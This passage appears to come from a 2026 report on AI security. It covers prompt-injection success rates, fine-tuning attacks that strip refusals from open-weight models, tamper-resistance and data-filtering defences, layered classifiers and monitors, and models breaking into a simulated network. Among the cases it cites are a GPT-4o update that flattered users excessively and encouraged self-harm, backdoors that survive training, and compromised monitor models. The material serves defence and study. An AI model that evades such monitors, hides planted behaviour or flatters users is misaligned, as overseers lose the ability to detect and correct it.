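| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
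| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 in total | 0% |

Gray Swan is a security company that runs public competitions in attacking AI models. OpenAI's figures come from 1,810 attacks selected from those competitions. The figures for the Claude models may come from a different selection, so the table does not show that Opus 5 is safer than Astra. Comparisons between two models from the same company are more reliable, and both companies' pairs show a large improvement.

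An attacker who can try repeatedly is much more likely to succeed. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8 per cent chance, at least one of ten would succeed 86 per cent of the time. The actual rate was lower than that even after 200 attempts, so successes probably clustered in certain scenarios, as they did with the poisoned agents. An average can therefore hide a task in which the agent is almost defenceless.

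OpenAI's test gives much lower attack success rates because it counts each attack separately. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect attacks, up from 96.23 per cent for its predecessor. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such percentages describe attempts in a test, not the probability of a breach in real use. Even so, at a failure rate of 0.21 per cent, about 2,100 in a million attacks of the same kind would succeed.

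Tests that researchers adapted to a particular defence have given much worse results than fixed tests.

### Whether training can solve the problem

The argument for training is that attack success rates have fallen quickly. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts against Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. In a public challenge that Willison (2026) describes, people made about 6,000 attempts by email to extract a secret from an assistant running on Opus 4.6, and all failed. A trained agent can also do tasks that a design like CaMeL rules out.

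The sceptics reply that a record of failed attacks is not a guarantee. Opus 4.6 withstood the 6,000 emails, but attackers hijacked it in most scenarios when it worked through a graphical interface. The security specialist Bruce Schneier said in 2025 that no agentic AI system was secure against these attacks (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, and Anthropic wrote of the earlier Opus 4.5 that even a 1 per cent success rate for attackers was a meaningful risk.

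In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code in auto mode that worked in about 80 per cent of runs. The agent ran the attacker's code while handling downloaded files. In some runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. A reader objected that this was not prompt injection, because the model never followed an instruction from the attacker. The objection is correct, and it strengthens the case for limiting permissions. Training a model to ignore hidden instructions does not stop an attack that uses none, but running the agent on an isolated machine without passwords or open internet access limits the damage from either kind of attack.

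Limits can also fail. The rule that protected Claude's web tool had an exception that let data out, and owners often grant broad permissions because narrow ones are inconvenient. But developers can find and correct a faulty rule in code, and the correction then holds whatever an attacker writes. Nobody can yet inspect a trained model and confirm that its ranking of sources will hold in the same way.

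How much to rely on training therefore depends on how much damage one successful injection could do. Training may be enough for an assistant that drafts replies for a person to check. For an agent that can move money or delete backups, it is sounder to follow Willison, who would not deploy a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, even after 6,000 attempts had failed.

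## Safeguards trained into the model

A developer can train a language model to respond safely, as well as guard it with separate programs, such as a filter that checks each request before the model receives it. The trained safeguard is in the model's weights, but no separate part of the file contains it. It exists only as a tendency in how the model responds. Anyone who copies the weights gets the safeguard too, though retraining them may weaken it.

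Training safeguards into a model can serve three aims. The first is refusal, where the model recognises a harmful request and declines it. The second is stability, which means that misleading input doesn't change what the model does. Training a model to rank its sources of instructions helps with this. The third is tamper resistance, which is how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard by changing the weights.

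A model can resist jailbreaks but lose that resistance when it is retrained. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tested a public Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that its developer had trained to refuse harmful requests. The model resisted jailbreaks well at first, but after the researchers retrained it, jailbreaks succeeded 72.5 per cent of the time, averaged over five kinds of retraining.

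### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the main method for making a model stable. It trains the model on inputs chosen to make it fail. The usual formula is

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the weights, x for an input, y for the right answer and δ for a change to the input, taken from a set S of permitted changes. L is the loss, which measures the model's error, and E is the average over the training examples.

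Each training update starts with a search for the permitted change to the input that causes the largest error, with the model's weights held fixed. The update then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on that changed input, and the search begins again with the new weights. If the search takes ten steps, each update requires about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training.

For images, the set S might contain every change that alters each pixel by at most a small amount. Words have no equally natural measure of distance, so developers of language models usually search over whole prompts, written by people or by another model such as OpenAI's GPT-Red. The correct response to such a prompt may be a refusal.

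The formula covers only the changes in S, and training against those can leave a model more exposed to changes outside S. Suppose two filters each compute a weighted sum of 100 measurements of a message and accept the message if the sum is above zero. Filter A gives every measurement a weight of 0.1, while filter B gives one measurement a weight of 3 and ignores the rest. A legitimate message scores 0.8 on both.

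| Change the attacker may make | Filter A's score | Filter B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Shift all 100 measurements by 0.1 | 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| Shift one measurement by 2 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.8 − 6 = −5.2 |

Adversarial training against many small shifts would favour filter B, which fails badly against one large shift.

The inner search also can't cover every input. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs of 20 tokens, far more than the number of particles in the known universe. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out that the worst behaviour testers find is therefore only a lower limit on the worst the model can do.

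### How researchers measure tamper resistance

To test a safeguard that suppresses knowledge, researchers retrain the protected model on text about the suppressed subject. They count how much text it needs before it does as well as an unprotected model:

R = min { n : L(θₙ) ≤ L(unprotected) }

Here θₙ stands for the weights after n tokens of retraining, and L is the loss on other text about the same subject. Some researchers count training steps instead of tokens, or score answers to test questions instead of measuring loss. The result also depends on how well the tester chooses the retraining settings. Better settings can only lower R, so published figures tend to overstate the safeguard's strength.

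Refusal needs a different measure, because the model still has the knowledge and only declines to use it. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. For each model and method of tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the highest score from those that lowered the model's result on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, a tester could count a ruined model as dangerous. One model fell from 59 to 18 per cent on the knowledge test when the researchers maximised harmfulness alone.

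Researchers tested 21 public models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had extra defences against tampering. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one method. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results, so size alone did not protect them.

Methods for removing knowledge after training, known as unlearning, have done little better. Che and colleagues applied eight of them to Llama 3 to suppress biology knowledge that could have dangerous uses. The method with the best overall result cut the model's score on a multiple-choice test from 70 to 26 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The most effective tampering raised the score back to 66 per cent. The researchers also report that leading unlearning methods could be undone within 16 steps of retraining.

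Developers often claim that their new defences withstand much more retraining than other researchers find. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares claims of resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of retraining examples with tests by other researchers. In those tests, the best defences applied after pretraining lasted only several hundred training steps.

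### TAR

The best-known attempt to train tamper resistance directly is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024. It applies the idea of adversarial training to the weights instead of the input. The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard and then repeats these steps:

1. Make a copy of the model and retrain it as an attacker would, for 64 steps.
2. Measure how much of the suppressed knowledge the copy has recovered.
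3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would recover less.
4. In the same adjustment, keep the model's responses to harmless text close to what they were.

In symbols, the developer looks for the weights that minimise

λ₁ · E_attack [ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

The first term is the average success of the simulated attacks, the second is the damage to ordinary abilities, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their relative importance. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result of a 64-step attack would take too much computing, so TAR calculates the correction on the attacked copy and applies it to the original.

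The safeguard's strength depended on the choice of tamper-resistance loss, L_TR. When the researchers rewarded the model for making the attacker's error as large as possible, it learned to block only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker quickly recovered. When they rewarded uncertainty about the next word instead, the model eventually learned to block all 64 steps.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biology version of TAR against 26 kinds of retraining, most of them 500 steps long. The protected model then averaged 35.2 per cent on the biology test, compared with 70.5 per cent for the unprotected model. TAR had already lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent before any attack. It did much less to preserve refusals, lowering the average success rate of jailbreaks after tampering only from 72.5 to 63.9 per cent. Tamirisa and colleagues also found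 TAR weaker against some retraining methods unlike those used in its training, just as adversarial training is weaker against unfamiliar kinds of input.

Later tests found that TAR can make a model much less capable. In Che and colleagues' comparison, TAR resisted tampering best of the eight methods, with a biology score of 36 per cent after the most effective attack. But its conversation score fell from 0.78 to 0.12 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the model often struggled to write fluently. Hossain and colleagues tested a TAR model that its developers had released. The protection lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the model scored 18 per cent on the knowledge test, compared with about 45 per cent for the unprotected model. About 8 points of that gap came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. When they applied TAR themselves to three models, it helped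 one slightly and the other two not at all.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had already cautioned against relying too heavily on methods of this kind. TAR is now mainly of historical interest, because it provided the first serious evidence that training could make tampering harder and an early warning of how much ability a model might lose in exchange.

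### Deep Ignorance

TAR is meant to protect a model that has already learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed the material before pretraining, so the model never learned it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using related but fairly harmless biology as a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons.

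The strictest filter removed every pretraining document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.42 per cent of the total. A milder version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. The classifier added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on the biology test. The original biology test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a version in which the model does not see the options together.

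They then retrained the models on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, more than ten times that of the best defences added after training. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text.

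An attacker could still afford this much retraining. The longest runs took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost around $100 if each processor rents for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good training text may be harder to get than computing power. The biology papers and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might require rarer expertise. They did not test how much dangerous material an attacker would need.

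#### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it when someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each one. The models trained on filtered data did well. Adding circuit breaking made them fail these questions too, so the two defences complement each other. No model withstood retraining combined with a supplied passage.

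This matters most for agents that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues argue that such an agent would add little, because a person who can find the passage could read it without help. Their argument is convincing for a single fact but less so for a task that requires finding and combining many facts. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether the same is true of large models.

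#### Knowledge and inclinations

Filtering training data seems to work better on precise knowledge than on general inclinations. When other researchers removed toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs only a few common words to be rude or to agree to a harmful request, whereas technical facts come from a small set of documents. Filtering has also failed in some technical cases. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, was ineffective. They also say it is unclear whether filtering can separate skills as closely linked as attacking and defending computer networks.

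### Filtering and suppression in 2026

A filter that removes whole documents discards harmless text along with the harmful, and misses short harmful passages in documents that are mostly harmless. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as the unwanted subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering worked better as models grew. The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth.

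Rathi and Radford also tested the concern that a model might have to understand a subject to know when to refuse questions about it. After the same refusal training, models that had never seen medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. Models trained on filtered documents refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. They suggest that a model can easily tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, and that this is enough for refusal. The filtered models were worse at distinguishing one medical field from another, so a developer could not easily set different rules for each.

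Developers of biological models already rely on filtering training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2 excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and the training data for ESM3-open excludes many viral proteins.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used some of the removed documents during training. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical text, which made the model worse at predicting it. They compared this method with filtering alone and with RMU, an unlearning method. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model.

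| Parameters | Document filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Filtering with DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

The advantage over document filtering grew from 3-fold at the smallest model size to 20-fold at the largest, with little harm to general ability. The largest model's 2.09 million tokens are still only 0.01 per cent of its training text. On medical exam questions, its lead over token filtering also disappeared by the end of the longest attack.

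Document filtering lasted for only 100,000 tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's test, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' models still resisted after 300 million. The two figures measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the model could predict medical articles as well as a small unfiltered model, which it may do partly by learning how such articles are written. O'Brien and colleagues asked a larger model for specific facts. A developer who quotes either figure as the strength of filtering should also state which test produced it.

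### The case for safeguards in the weights

Safeguards trained into a model's weights still work when nobody is operating the model responsibly. Someone who downloads a model can delete a separate filter in minutes, and a thief who steals the weights from a company doesn't have to take the filter. In both cases, the model still has its trained refusals and the deliberate gaps in its knowledge until someone makes the effort to change them.

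Safeguards that withstand retraining can also protect people who mean no harm. Hossain and colleagues found that retraining on harmless data often weakened refusals, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may damage the safeguards without noticing. Filtered pretraining avoided that problem in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, because the model had no hidden knowledge for retraining to bring back.

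Even a modest barrier may deter attackers who lack time, data or skill, such as curious amateurs, but it is unlikely to stop a state. Casper and colleagues doubt that current methods add enough time and expense to matter, since some attacks take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### The case against

Further training can remove every safeguard that researchers have tested thoroughly. Casper and colleagues accept this as a general rule, and say that developers can only hope to make harmful retraining "sufficiently onerous". No experiment supports a publisher's claim that a model is tamper-proof.

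Verification is also difficult, because a safeguard's strength before tampering is a poor guide to how long it will last. Training programs keep running averages of past gradients to steady their steps. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, suppression raised the smallest model's loss on medical text by 10.99 when it shared these averages with ordinary training, but by only 0.47 when the averages were separate. The first model appeared to have lost far more medical knowledge, yet both needed about the same amount of retraining to recover.

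Training may also hide a planted behaviour instead of removing it, as adversarial training did with some of the models in *Sleeper Agents*. Filtering pretraining data to exclude knowledge carries less of this risk, but a filter for biology would do nothing about a backdoor in code.

These objections matter more for a published model, where an imperfect safeguard in the weights may be the only layer of defence left, than for a model behind a company's own controls, where it is one of several.

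### Open-weight models and services

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. A company that offers a model only as a service keeps the weights and sees every request, so it has several controls that a publisher of open weights lacks.

| | Open-weight model | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | The user can remove them | The company keeps them running |
| Monitoring of misuse | No central record | The company can log requests and close accounts |
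| Retraining by outsiders | Unrestricted | Impossible, or only through the company |
| A fault found after release | Existing copies stay in use | The company can correct or withdraw the model |

Two OpenAI models illustrate the last difference. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, learned from outside testers that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

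Attackers can also alter the weights of closed models through services that let customers fine-tune them, although *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) treats such changes as a threat to open-weight models alone. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which ten examples were enough to remove the refusals of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI offered only as a service. The company running such a service can screen the training data, limit the changes and test the result, so defences that fail against an unrestricted attacker may be useful there. In one trial, a defence called Booster cut a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 when only 2 per cent of the retraining data was harmful and retraining lasted at most 64 steps, but it had almost no effect against the full attack.

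A company that offers a model as a service can even benefit from the main weakness of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could run a model without dangerous knowledge and connect it to a protected database only for trusted customers, such as approved laboratories. A company that publishes the model's weights cannot limit access to trusted users in this way.

Before releasing a model, developers can still test a copy that they have deliberately retrained to be harmful. They can also offer the model first as a service or to a small group while they watch for problems. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published the results of such a test before releasing the model.

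## Whether several defences together are stronger than one

Every defence described so far fails against some attacks. Filters miss poisoned documents, scanners miss some backdoors, and a poisoned model can carry a valid signature. The usual answer is defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that if one fails, others may still stop the attack. How much this helps depends on whether the same attacks get past all of them.

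### The argument and its arithmetic

The argument has three premises:

1. Each layer stops some of the attacks that reach it.
2. The layers fail for different reasons, so an attack that gets past one has no better chance than any other of getting past the next.
3. An attacker has to get past all of them.

If all three are true, the share of attacks that succeed is the product of the shares that each layer misses:

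P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

If defences fail independently, three layers that each miss 10 per cent of attacks together let through only 0.1 per cent. Layering is attractive in this field because no single defence is very good on its own.

The second premise is more likely to fail. Suppose that 5 per cent of attacks defeat all three layers for a shared reason, while each layer still misses 10 per cent overall. About 5 per cent of attacks then get through, 50 times the 0.1 per cent expected from multiplying the three miss rates. A fourth layer with the same weakness would not help. Testing the layers one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each would still miss 10 per cent.

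Even a weak connection between failures matters. For two layers, the share of attacks that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each layer misses 10 per cent, the two together miss 1 per cent when ρ is 0, 2.8 per cent when it is 0.2 and 5.5 per cent when it is 0.5.

A small chance per attempt also adds up. With a 0.1 per cent chance each time, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 independent tries is

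1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A defender can lower the attacker's chance of ever succeeding by adding a layer or by reacting to failed attempts. A fourth independent layer that also misses 10 per cent would cut that chance to about 9.5 per cent. If the defender instead keeps three layers, but each failed attempt has a 1 per cent chance of getting the attacker shut out for good, the chance is about 9 per cent, however many attempts the attacker planned. Real attempts are rarely independent, though, as the clustered successes in the tests of poisoned agents and of prompt injection showed.

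The third premise fails when an attacker can keep partial progress. An intruder who gets past the first barrier in a network can often stay there and work on the next, whereas an attacker whose message a filter blocks has to start again. If each of three barriers fails one time in ten, an intruder who keeps their progress would need about 30 tries on average to get past all three, instead of 1,000.

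An attacker may also take a route that avoids some layers. For example, a signature on the weights does not stop an instruction hidden in an email. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* examines several routes by which a dormant instruction could reach many agents, and finds that neither scanning the model nor filtering prompts can close all of them. An organisation should therefore count the defences on each route, because the total can be misleading.

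### Weaknesses that AI defences share

Companies often use one language model to monitor another. If both come from the same base model, both may have a behaviour that someone planted in it. Even a monitor without the planted behaviour may share the other model's blind spots. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could also pass a secret loyalty to its successors through the training data it writes for them, so a newer model is not automatically an independent check on an older one.

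One proposed defence is to buy models from several developers and have staff use each model to check the others' work. This would limit the effect of a compromise at one developer. But developers collect much of the same public text, so one poisoned source could reach several of them. A customer may also send every request through a single gateway such as LiteLLM, and an attacker who controls the gateway can alter all the models' replies.

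Filters trained on the same examples are likely to miss the same things, and an attacker who poisons those examples can weaken every filter at once.

Several defences can fail together if the same credential gets past all of them. At LiteLLM, access to the code and the approval rule for releases were meant to be separate controls, but in October one stolen token defeated both. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that agents often run with credentials that can also change backups, so a single failure could destroy both the data and the backups needed to restore it.

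An attacker may also compromise the monitor, because it has to read the text it judges, and instructions hidden in that text can reach it too. Safeguards can even obstruct each other, as when Claude Code's auto mode blocked the agent's attempt to stop a malicious program.

### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's unusually detailed measurements of a layered safeguard, a set of filters that stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The filters address misuse and do not protect the model from tampering, but the measurements show how layers perform when many people attack them.

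One layer of defence is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. A second is an input classifier, which checks the user's message. A third is an output classifier, which checks the reply as the model generates it. After every token, this classifier estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful, and it stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. Sharma and colleagues compare the arrangement to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes seldom line up.

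Both classifiers are trained on examples that a language model produces with guidance from the same written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, called the "constitution". A subject missing from the list could therefore leave a gap in both classifiers, although correcting the list can also repair both.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past the safeguards on most questions in a subject. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody found one that got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. One reported jailbreak seemed to do this, but a bug in the software around the output classifier had let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the reply.

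The early version, which went through the thousands of hours of human testing, also refused many harmless requests. Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it automatically on jailbreak attempts kept out of its training. The model refused 14 per cent of these attempts without classifiers and more than 95 per cent with them. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

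#### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that separate classifiers for the question and the answer missed some harmful exchanges, because each part looked harmless on its own. They replaced the two with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the question.

This improved detection but cost more, so they added a cheap first stage that examines everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads the guarded model's internal activity. It costs almost nothing, since the model has to compute that activity anyway. About 5.5 per cent of traffic goes on to a separate language model, and for those exchanges the two scores are combined:

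z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

The table compares four systems. Testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions, and an attack counted as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | High-risk attacks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
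| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The two-stage system's large saving in computing is well established, but its gain in security is less certain because the counts of high-risk attacks are so small. At the older design's rate, testers would have been expected to find about 3.7 such attacks in 198,000 attempts, with roughly a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. Specialists outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

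Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent from 2025. The table uses their own newer implementation of the older design, and compared with that, refusals fell only from 0.073 to 0.050 per cent. These figures count every refusal, including justified ones.

#### What the measurements say about layering

A single classifier that had access to the whole exchange did at least as well as two that each had access to part of it, so adding layers is a poor substitute for giving one layer the information it needs.

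A cascade, in which a cheap stage decides what an expensive one will see, also differs from defence in depth. If the cheap stage misses an attack, the expensive stage never examines it. Suppose that each stage independently misses 10 per cent of attacks and that the system refuses only what both of them flag. The share that gets through is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

which is worse than either stage alone. Anthropic compensates by making the first stage very suspicious. It passes on about 110 exchanges for each one that the system finally refuses. If every layer can refuse by itself, the attacks they miss multiply down, but their mistakes add up. Three independent layers that each wrongly refuse 0.1 per cent of harmless requests would together refuse about 0.3 per cent.

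Cunningham and colleagues also measured how far the safeguards' judgements overlapped, using about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break them. Two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with a separate classifier's. Combining the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and took less computation. All three had learned from the same kind of data, so the benefit probably came from the probe reading internal activity instead of text. The researchers chose the weights using the same exchanges they tested on, which slightly favours every combination, but equal weights did almost as well.

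Defences that fail separately against a user's clever prompt may fail together when an insider edits the model's weights. A probe depends on the guarded model's activations, so someone who retrains the model could change its behaviour and mislead the probe in one step. Retraining the model would not affect a separate classifier.

### Whether layers make attacks slow and costly

Defenders often make the more modest claim that even if a determined attacker can pass every layer, each one takes time and money to get past, and the delay gives someone a chance to notice the attack. This argument gets weaker as AI agents make an attacker's time cheaper.

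On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its hardest simulated company network. The network had separate zones for office work, administration and research. Internal traffic was encrypted or signed, administrators had a dedicated computer, and individual machines had automatic protection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The models began with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain administrative control of the research zone.

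AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Nobody had planted a way in for the models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). In April, the best result on a smaller and weakly defended network was 3 successes in 10 attempts, by Claude Mythos Preview.

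Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. $10,000 would therefore pay for about 60 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra.

The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, which are active in the public versions.
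- Automatic protection was running, but no person or AI system responded to alerts.
- A setup error in a router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.
- One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked any updates from September 2026 or later.

Because of the router error, the test provides little evidence about the outermost layer. The lack of defenders matters even more, because delaying an attacker helps only if someone uses the time to respond. The result is strong evidence that passive layers no longer do much to hinder an attacker with a model of this quality. It doesn't show how the models would have done against a team that investigated alerts and cut off suspicious machines.

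Other conditions may have made the result look less serious than it is. Zorz notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve its performance. The simulated network was also small and had none of the cloud services that most companies use. Older systems and careless users might make a real company easier to attack, though its cloud provider's monitoring might hinder an attacker.

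#### Cheaper repairs

With AI, finding and fixing flaws also takes less work. A patch protects everyone who installs it, so a defender's discovery can help more people than an attacker's. Developers can also search their own code before release, with information that outsiders lack.

There is some evidence that this is happening. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, when the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. But Dave Chismon of the NCSC warned in the same article that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One likely reason is that a defender's agent could shut down the wrong server and cause the outage it was supposed to prevent, while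 an attacker usually loses little if their agent breaks a server.

Two months later, however, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. None of the weaknesses involved was new. The agency concluded that established security practices still work but that organisations have less room for error. A record number of patches suggests that many of these attacks were avoidable, but it doesn't prove that defenders are ahead, because a patch protects only the machines it is installed on.

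The AISI test is a harder case, because the models did original security research instead of relying on known weaknesses. The institute's simulation did not include updates from September onwards, which might have closed the paths the models used. Easier repair helps mainly with ordinary software, since nobody can yet repair a backdoor in a model's weights with the same confidence.

### Four layers against tampering

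Banerjee and Aarne intend their four groups of defences to work together as layers. Infrastructure security, data auditing and model auditing cover different attacks, so an attacker rarely faces all of them. The table shows which of them could stop each of four attacks described earlier.

| Attack | Infrastructure security | Data auditing | Model auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned text on public websites | No | Yes | Yes |
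| Post-training data altered by an employee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights replaced after testing | Yes | No | Only if someone repeats the tests |
| Instructions hidden in an email to an agent | No | No | No |

AI control could limit the damage from all four attacks because it restricts what even a compromised model can do. Banerjee and Aarne consider it the least developed layer.

A "yes" in the table means only that the layer has a chance of working. Banerjee and Aarne judge all four layers to be "significantly underdeveloped". Infrastructure security still involves hard engineering problems, data audits can't easily detect poisoned data disguised as innocent text, and model audits can't easily detect backdoors hidden among trillions of parameters. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will get the necessary work funded. They conclude that developers need to invest in all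 the layers at once, because none gives complete protection.

That conclusion is reasonable, but it leaves open how much protection the combination would give. Calculating that requires knowing each layer's failure rate and how far the failures overlap, and Banerjee and Aarne estimate neither. Anthropic could measure its classifiers because it sent the same attacks through the whole system. To test the layers against tampering in a comparable way, a developer could run poisoned data through its filters, train a model on whatever survived, and then ask inspectors who knew nothing about the poison to examine the model.

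The layers can also strengthen each other, which simple multiplication leaves out. Banerjee and Aarne point out that auditing a model is usually easier with access to its training data. With Lamerton and Roger's loyal models, for example, a small sample of the training conversations revealed what repeated questioning had not. Provenance records would similarly help inspectors decide which sources to examine first.

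Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise exercises to test the layers. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into a developer's infrastructure, and specialist companies would try to sabotage or subvert models on separate test equipment. The companies would begin with full access and full knowledge of the defences, then lose these advantages round by round. This would show the weakest set of defences that still catches the attack.

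Banerjee and Aarne separate the two kinds of exercise because few teams are expert in both. This makes the exercises easier to staff, but it could miss the shared weaknesses that most undermine the case for layered defences. A team that breaks into the network might find a password that opens both the training data and the monitoring system, then stop because its part of the exercise is over. At least some exercises should let the same group go on to use the password to alter the model.

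## Containing and recovering from a compromise

Robustness is a system's ability to resist an attack. Resilience is its ability to keep working acceptably under attack and return to a trusted state afterwards. Since every known defence fails against some attacks, the owner of an AI system needs both.

NIST's guide *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (2021) sets four goals: anticipate, withstand, recover and adapt. A company that runs a coding assistant can anticipate an attack by keeping signed copies of the model and a list of everything that depends on it. It can withstand one by continuing its essential work with an older model that has no permission to run commands. To recover, it must return to a state it has good reason to trust. It adapts by changing the system so the same attack would fail next time.

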